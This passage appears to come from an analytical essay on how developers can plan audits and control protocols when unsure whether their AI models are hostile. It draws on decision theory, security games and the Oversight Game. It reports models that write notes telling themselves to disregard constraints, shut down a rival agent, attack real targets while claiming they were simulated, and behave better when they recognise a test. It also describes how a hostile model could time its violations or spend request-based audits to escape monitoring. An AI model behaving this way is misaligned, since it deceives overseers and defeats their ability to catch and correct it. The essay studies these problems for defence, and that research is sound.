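One of the six cases fits this pattern less well. OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model writing notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In one note, quoted in Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*, the model wrote that it does "not answer to corporations or governments". This is the closest any of these reports comes to a declaration of independence. But in the same note, the model described the user as an equal and expected their exchange of information to benefit both. Taken literally, the note rejects obedience but keeps a shared interest, so the motives are mixed. OpenAI cautions that the six reports are individual instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

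There is also some evidence of conflict over resources. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had several Claude agents share a workspace and compete for resources and ratings. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although the rival was another AI agent and the experiment made them compete.

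### How confident are the developers?

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties and repeated a "very low" alignment risk rating for Claude Fable 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating measures the chance of serious harm, which depends partly on what the models can do and how well the company's safeguards work, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic thought its models had become hostile.

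Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to addressing motive when it claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the particular training of the models it assesses, and alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. For example, a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would undermine the alignment tests and perhaps also the good record of earlier models.

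METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. An outside review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it does not independently measure what the models want.

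### Why motives are hard to read

A model's account of itself is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic showed the same results to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

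Good behaviour in tests can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is fully opposed, and that a harmless model would pass a test 95 percent of the time. If an opposed model would pass only 10 percent of the time, one pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 1 percent. But if an opposed model can recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, one pass lowers the estimate only to 9.5 percent, and ten independent passes in a row would still leave it at about 6 percent.

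Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In a real environment, they might have behaved well, or they might have found a reason to call it simulated too, as Mythos 5 had.

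The known incidents are also a biased sample, because investigators can only study behaviour that somebody noticed. The July agents were probably not patient saboteurs, since a patient saboteur would be unlikely to join a conspicuous attack on a well-known company. But their behaviour is little help in judging whether models that cause no incidents are harmless or waiting for a chance to do harm.

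Full opposition is a claim about which gambles a model would take, and none of these investigations was designed to measure that. An action shows only that the model chose it over the alternatives it considered. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test might do almost anything to pass, or it might have stopped if the harm to others had been slightly greater. The evidence counts against full opposition in these particular models, but a developer cannot work out the models' payoffs from it.

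### Harm without hostility

Worst-case planning may still be necessary even if the damage came from models trying to pass a test, because a model need not be hostile to find a gap in a protocol. Running many copies makes it more likely that one will. If each agent independently has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a certain gap, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is 99.8 percent. If the agents share what they find, all of them can then use it. At Hugging Face, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours joined the attack soon after it began.

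A developer should therefore assume that capable models will find the gap, but their motive still affects which gap to close first. Consider a developer that has time to close only one of two gaps. The scoring gap gives access to information about a test, and using it does damage worth 2. The deletion gap lets an agent destroy customers' data, which does damage worth 20 but helps with no task:

| | Model wants only to pass | Fully opposed model |
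|---|---|---|
| **Close the scoring gap** | Loses 0 | Loses 20 |
| **Close the deletion gap** | Loses 2 | Loses 2 |

Closing the scoring gap is better only if the developer is more than 90 percent sure that the model is not fully opposed. The 2026 incidents might justify that much confidence about the models involved, but the developer would need to be as sure about a new model.

### Does treating models as enemies make them hostile?

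Some people object that worst-case planning could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI systems turning against people. A model might learn from this writing that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about aligned AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. The effects shrank but persisted after *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable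 assistant.

This is good evidence that training text can influence how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that cautious developers are making their models hostile. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers deliberately increased the amount of one kind of text, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a large model trained on ordinary writing. A high misalignment score also doesn't show that a model has a lasting aim of its own, because the model may only have learned what an AI character usually does next in a story.

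Using a protocol that treats a model as untrusted is also different from training the model on text about hostile AI, because an audit plan that never enters the training data cannot influence the model in this way. The large drop in the experiment came from adding text about well-behaved AI, which a developer can do while keeping all its audits.

How a developer treats a model might also matter more directly. A model that expects the developer to shut it down whatever it does has little to lose by attacking, as in the game that Salib and Goldstein describe. This effect depends on the model thinking ahead about its own future, and Tice and colleagues' experiment does not test it. The remedy would be a deal between the developer and the model, which the developer can combine with audits.

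Caution could be worthwhile even if it made hostility somewhat more likely. Suppose a cautious protocol reduces the damage a hostile model would do from 10 to 4, but the discussion around it raises the chance of hostility from 10 to 12 percent. The developer's expected loss still falls, from 1 to 0.48. The chance of hostility would have to rise above 25 percent before the protocol did more harm than good.

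## What can be assumed between full opposition and full cooperation?

A developer that thinks its model is probably not hostile, but cannot be sure, can plan for both possibilities. It can assign a probability to each, work with a range of probabilities, or look for a plan that would not be a bad mistake in either case. It can also give the model reasons to ask for supervision. These approaches require different knowledge about the model and fail in different ways if that knowledge is wrong.

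The earlier game with two periods and one audit makes them easy to compare. Suppose the developer announces that it will audit early with probability *p*, somewhere between 1/3 and 1/2. Its expected loss is then *p* against the deterrable model and 1 − *p*/2 against the fully opposed one, so a higher rate helps against the second and hurts against the first. (As before, 1/3 stands for a rate just above it.)

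### A probability for each type of model

Early game theorists assumed that players know each other's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi dropped this assumption in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Bayesian Players*, three articles from 1967–68, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. He modelled each player as one of several *types*. According to Econlib, a type combines a set of possible preferences with the probabilities that the player assigns to the other players' types.

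Suppose the developer thinks its model is fully opposed with probability *q* and deterrable otherwise. Its expected loss is

*q* × (1 − *p*/2) + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

Raising *p* from 1/3 to 1/2 reduces the developer's expected loss by 1/12 against the fully opposed model and increases it by 1/6 against the deterrable one. The cautious rate of 1/2 is therefore better only if *q* is above 2/3. If *q* is 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.38 at a rate of 1/3 and 0.53 at a rate of 1/2.

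This threshold is 2/3 regardless of how much the deterrable model would lose from detection, but it depends on how much damage an audit prevents. Here an audit prevents half the damage. If it prevented all of it, the threshold would fall to 50 percent, and if it prevented only a tenth, the threshold would rise to 91 percent, because auditing early would then do little to limit the damage from a fully opposed model.

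The amount of damage each model would do matters even more. A fully opposed model might use its one violation to do 100 times as much damage as a deterrable model would, in which case the cautious rate is better whenever *q* is above about 2 percent.

A realistic case also needs more than two types. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model is fully opposed, a 60 percent chance that it would lose 1 if detected, and a 30 percent chance that it would lose only 0.5. An early audit rate of 33 percent does not deter the third type, so the developer's expected loss is 0.53. A rate of 40 percent deters both the second and third types and reduces the expected loss to 0.44, but a rate of 50 percent raises it to 0.53 again. A deterrable model that doubts the announcement would be another type, because a type includes the model's beliefs.

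### Should an unlikely type decide the plan?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that maximin is irrational because it lets the worst case decide, however improbable that case is. He says a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. He also imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin recommends the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

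The two-period game has the same feature. If the chance of full opposition were one in a thousand, the maximin strategy would still be to audit early half the time, with an expected loss of about 0.50 instead of 0.33.

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would follow maximin. Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no empirical basis. A developer could make the same objection, since past incidents do not provide a probability for a new model.

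Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose you can choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins an election and receiving $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as though the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, a developer that announces a rate of 50 percent instead of 33 percent is acting as though full opposition has a probability of at least 2/3, even if it has never thought of a number. Harsanyi also appealed to theorems of Bayesian decision theory, which show that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions must act as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of subjective probabilities. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

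This is a good argument against choosing the cautious rate without thinking about what it implies. But it doesn't give the developer a probability it can trust, because a person can be consistent and still badly wrong. The difficulty is greatest when the stakes are high. If the threshold is 2 percent, the developer has to tell a 1 percent chance of full opposition from a 3 percent chance, without a long record of similar models to draw on.

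Harsanyi's objection also applies only to the developer's uncertainty about the model's type. That type is settled before the developer chooses an audit plan, much as the plane's condition is settled before the traveller chooses a job, so it makes sense to ask how probable each type is. The developer can put a 10 percent probability on full opposition and still assume, as the calculations above do, that a fully opposed model would respond to the plan by picking the worst moment.

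### A range of probabilities

A developer that cannot defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), analyse a rule for this situation. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probabilities and judges each plan by the least favourable of them:

value of a plan = min over all *P* in *C* of the expected payoff under *P*.

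If the set contains one probability, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible probability, it is maximin.

Suppose the developer thinks the chance of full opposition is between 5 and 40 percent. For any audit rate up to 50 percent, the fully opposed model does more damage than the deterrable one, so the least favourable probability is 40 percent. Because 40 percent is below 2/3, the developer announces an audit rate of 33 percent and expects to lose at most 0.53. If the range were 5 to 80 percent, it would announce 50 percent and expect to lose at most 0.70.

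Only the top of the range matters here, so two engineers who put the chance of full opposition at 5 and 40 percent can agree on the audit rate without settling their disagreement. If the damage at stake were 100 times as large, they would agree on the cautious rate instead, because both figures are above 2 percent.

The rule also avoids Harsanyi's argument from bets. Suppose a developer thinks the chance that its model is fully opposed is between 30 and 70 percent, and cares only about the average amount of money it wins. Under the rule, a bet that pays $100 if the model is fully opposed is worth $30 to the developer, and so is the opposite bet. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth $50, because it gives an even chance of winning $100 whatever the model is like. Someone with a single probability would value at least one of the original bets at $50 or more. The developer's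 choice between the two bets therefore doesn't reveal a single probability behind its behaviour.

The preference for the coin toss is an example of what Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Their theorem lists this condition with four others. The most distinctive of these weakens the independence condition of expected utility theory. The usual condition requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportions, with any third option, including one that could act as a hedge. The weaker condition requires this only when the third option's value does not depend on the unknown facts. A person's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if the person follows the rule for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

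The theorem derives the set *C* from a person's preferences. It doesn't include a method for choosing the set from evidence, and a developer could choose one so wide that the plan depends on a far-fetched probability. Harsanyi's complaint would then apply again.

### How much would the developer regret?

A developer can also choose a plan without assigning probabilities to the model's possible types, by using *minimax regret*. A plan's regret for a given type is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss the developer could have achieved by knowing the type. The developer picks the plan whose largest regret across the types is smallest.

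In the two-period game, the best the developer can do is lose 3/4 against the fully opposed model and 1/3 against the deterrable one. Its regret at rate *p* is therefore

(1 − *p*/2) − 3/4 = 1/4 − *p*/2 against the fully opposed model,

*p* − 1/3 against the deterrable model.

The first falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *p* = 7/18. The regret there is 1/18 against either type:

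| Early audit rate | Regret if the model is fully opposed | Regret if the model is deterrable |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (33%) | 0.083 | 0 |
| 7/18 (39%) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1/2 (50%) | 0 | 0.167 |

This looks like a sensible compromise. The developer doesn't need to judge which type is more likely, but it does need a complete list of types. A rate of 39 percent doesn't deter a model that loses less than about 0.57 from detection. If the developer has overlooked a model that would lose 0.5, that model violates at once and the developer loses 0.81. A rate of 40 percent would have kept the developer's loss to 0.40, so the regret is 0.41 instead of 0.056. Adding this model to the list moves the best rate to 40 percent, where the largest regret is 0.067.

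A standard criticism of minimax regret is that an option the developer rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the developer could also offer the model free computing power. This would reduce the developer's loss to 0.10 against the deterrable model but raise it to 1.20 against the fully opposed one, which would use the computing power in its attack. If the developer has to choose one plan outright, it rejects this offer because the regret could be 0.45. But the offer still lowers the best achievable loss against the deterrable model, from which regret is measured, from 0.33 to 0.10. As a result, the audit rate that minimizes the largest regret falls from 39 to 33 percent, which seems odd given that the developer never makes the offer.

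The four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the developer has to supply | What it secures | Early audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A probability for each type | The lowest average loss, if the probabilities are right | 33% if *q* is below 2/3, 50% if above |
| Worst expected loss over a range | A range for each probability | A cap on expected loss for every probability in the range | 33% if the top of the range is below 2/3, 50% if above |
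| Minimax regret | A complete list of types | A cap on the regret against every type listed | 39% |
| Maximin | Its own losses and a list of the model's options | A cap on expected loss, whatever the model's motive | 50% |

### When payoffs lie within a range

The two-period game has only a few types, but a developer may be unsure about the value of every task. Security researchers face this problem when they estimate what an attacker wants. *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games* (Nguyen) describes two competing approaches, probability models and robust methods that need no probabilities. The choice generally depends on the available data. Some earlier robust methods put each payoff within a range and optimized for the worst values. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues,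 2014) proposed minimax regret as a less conservative alternative.

Suppose a developer can audit either task A or task B. It loses 4 if it misses a violation on A, and somewhere between 1 and 4 if it misses one on B. The model is fully opposed and has access to the exact figure for B. Under maximin, the developer assumes this figure is 4 and audits each task half the time, which limits its expected loss to 2. But if the figure is really 1, the developer could have limited its expected loss to 0.8, so its regret is 1.2. Auditing A 65 percent of the time halves the largest regret to 0.6, but the expected loss can then reach 2.6.

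Sometimes the two rules agree. Suppose the model in the two-period game can certainly be deterred, but its loss from detection could be anywhere from 1 to 8. Both rules then recommend a rate of 33 percent, because a lower rate would fail to deter a model that loses only 1. The developer needs a defensible lower limit on the loss, but the upper limit does not affect the rate.

In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues applied minimax regret to wildlife protection, where rangers patrol a park and poachers choose where to set snares. Their main method, ARROW, allows each side's payoffs to vary within a range and allows for poachers who make imperfect choices. It mostly treats the game as zero-sum, so it takes the poachers' motive as known and treats only the value of each place as uncertain.

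The researchers first tested whether poachers behave like perfect game players. They used a year of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which was divided into 2,423 squares of one square kilometre. The records included 2,352 attacks. The researchers fitted several models of poachers' behaviour to 80 percent of the attacks and used them to predict the rest. Predictions that assumed a perfectly rational attacker were extremely poor. The best model allowed for mistakes and included patrols, animal density, the penalty for being caught and the distance a poacher had to travel. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

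The researchers then compared methods on randomly generated parks. ARROW had significantly lower maximum regret than maximin or a version of minimax regret that assumed perfectly rational attackers. The test favoured ARROW, because the simulated attackers behaved as ARROW assumes and maximum regret is what ARROW is designed to minimise. The comparison with real patrols has the same problem. On ten random sets of 50 squares from the Ugandan park, ARROW's plans had much lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols, but no rangers tried the plans in the field.

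A developer would have trouble copying the behavioural part. Developers have no record of thousands of deliberate violations by their models, and a capable model may be much closer to a perfect game player than a poacher is. The version for perfectly rational attackers may therefore suit developers better, since it needs no such record. It is also fast, taking 53 seconds on average for games with 800 targets.

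Nguyen and colleagues also studied how to choose where to gather more information. They simulated drone flights that halved the uncertainty about the squares they covered. Choosing the flight path by its likely effect on regret worked significantly better than choosing it at random. A developer could likewise investigate how much damage a flaw in each task would do, starting with the tasks where the answer would most affect its audit plan.

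### Starting from cooperation

All these methods start with an opponent and then allow that it may be less hostile. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead starts with cooperation. It addresses the loss of control that occurs when people trust a system too much or cannot keep up with its decisions.

In their game, a frozen AI system proposes an action at each step. A second, trainable part of the AI decides whether to *play* (act without consulting the human) or *ask*. At the same time, the human decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

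The main theorem states that if the AI does at least as well by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. It requires two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that there is a shared quantity Φ, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. It follows that

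AI's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour,

human's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's behaviour.

The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's separate term does not fall when the AI stops asking.

The proof takes two steps. First, suppose the AI gains 3 by playing instead of asking. The human's behaviour has not changed, so the whole gain must come from a rise of 3 in Φ. Second, the human's payoff rises by the same 3 plus any change in the human's separate term. If that term rises by 1, perhaps because answering requests is a nuisance, the human gains 4. If it fell by 5, because the human valued the requests for their own sake, the human would lose 2, but the second condition rules out this case.

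The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players identical payoffs, but the theorem is then trivial. Overman and Bayati also describe a version where the human's only remedy is to shut the system down. That version requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the human as to the AI, so an action that benefits the AI at the human's expense would not meet this requirement.

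The paper proves weaker results for interests that nearly match. If each player's reward at each step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, then when the AI gains by switching to playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the first experiment, κ = 0.01 allows a loss of up to 4, which equals the penalty for 40 requests in that experiment at 0.1 each.

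The first experiment used a small grid with a frozen AI that had learned an efficient route to a goal. The researchers then put lava in three places on it. The human in the simulation could recognise danger but did not know the way, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. Both players received the same reward, with a large penalty for entering lava and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, while asking and overseeing fell from about half the time to 28 percent. In a further test, the players had different penalties for asking and overseeing and settled on different rates, but still avoided every violation.

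The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant has to carry out vague instructions with tools such as email or payment services. In one, it gives guests access to a smart lock and has to check who should get in and for how long. On 30 scenarios held back from training, the AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The overseer's figures were 99.8 and 2.7 percent. A language model also played the human, so no people took part. The scenarios assumed that oversight always led to a safe result, so they provide little evidence about a fallible monitor.

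These experiments are good evidence that two systems with the same reward can learn to tell when supervision is worthwhile, but they cannot show what happens when their rewards differ.

### If the model does not want supervision

The theorem gives no protection against a fully opposed model. Anything such a model gained by acting without asking would be a loss for the human, which the theorem rules out. The two conditions can therefore hold for a fully opposed model only if it never gains from avoiding supervision, but a developer would be worried that it does.

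The developer also cannot make the conditions hold just by choosing the training reward. A model trained on a shared reward may have learned to ask because asking was useful during training, even though its own aims are different. It could then ask at every risky step in a test but stop asking when it had a real chance to do damage.

Overman and Bayati don't let the human override an AI that chooses to play, because they want to study what makes an AI ask voluntarily. This makes a hostile AI especially harmful. In the two-period game, a developer that audited only on request would never audit a fully opposed model's violation, so it would lose 1 instead of the 0.75 it could guarantee with random audits. It would also lose 1 instead of 0.33 against the deterrable model, because nothing would deter that model if it could avoid an audit by not asking for one.

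Audit requests are still useful if the model is benign, because it can flag uncertain steps that random audits would mostly miss. The developer can get this benefit without losing its protection against a hostile model by keeping separate budgets for requested and random audits. Suppose the developer has two audits for ten periods, and answering a request uses one up. A hostile model can request audits of two harmless pieces of work and then commit its violation with no risk of an audit. If the developer instead answers requests from a separate budget and draws its two audits at random, ignoring the requests, the violation succeeds 80 percent of the time, the same as if the model had made no requests.
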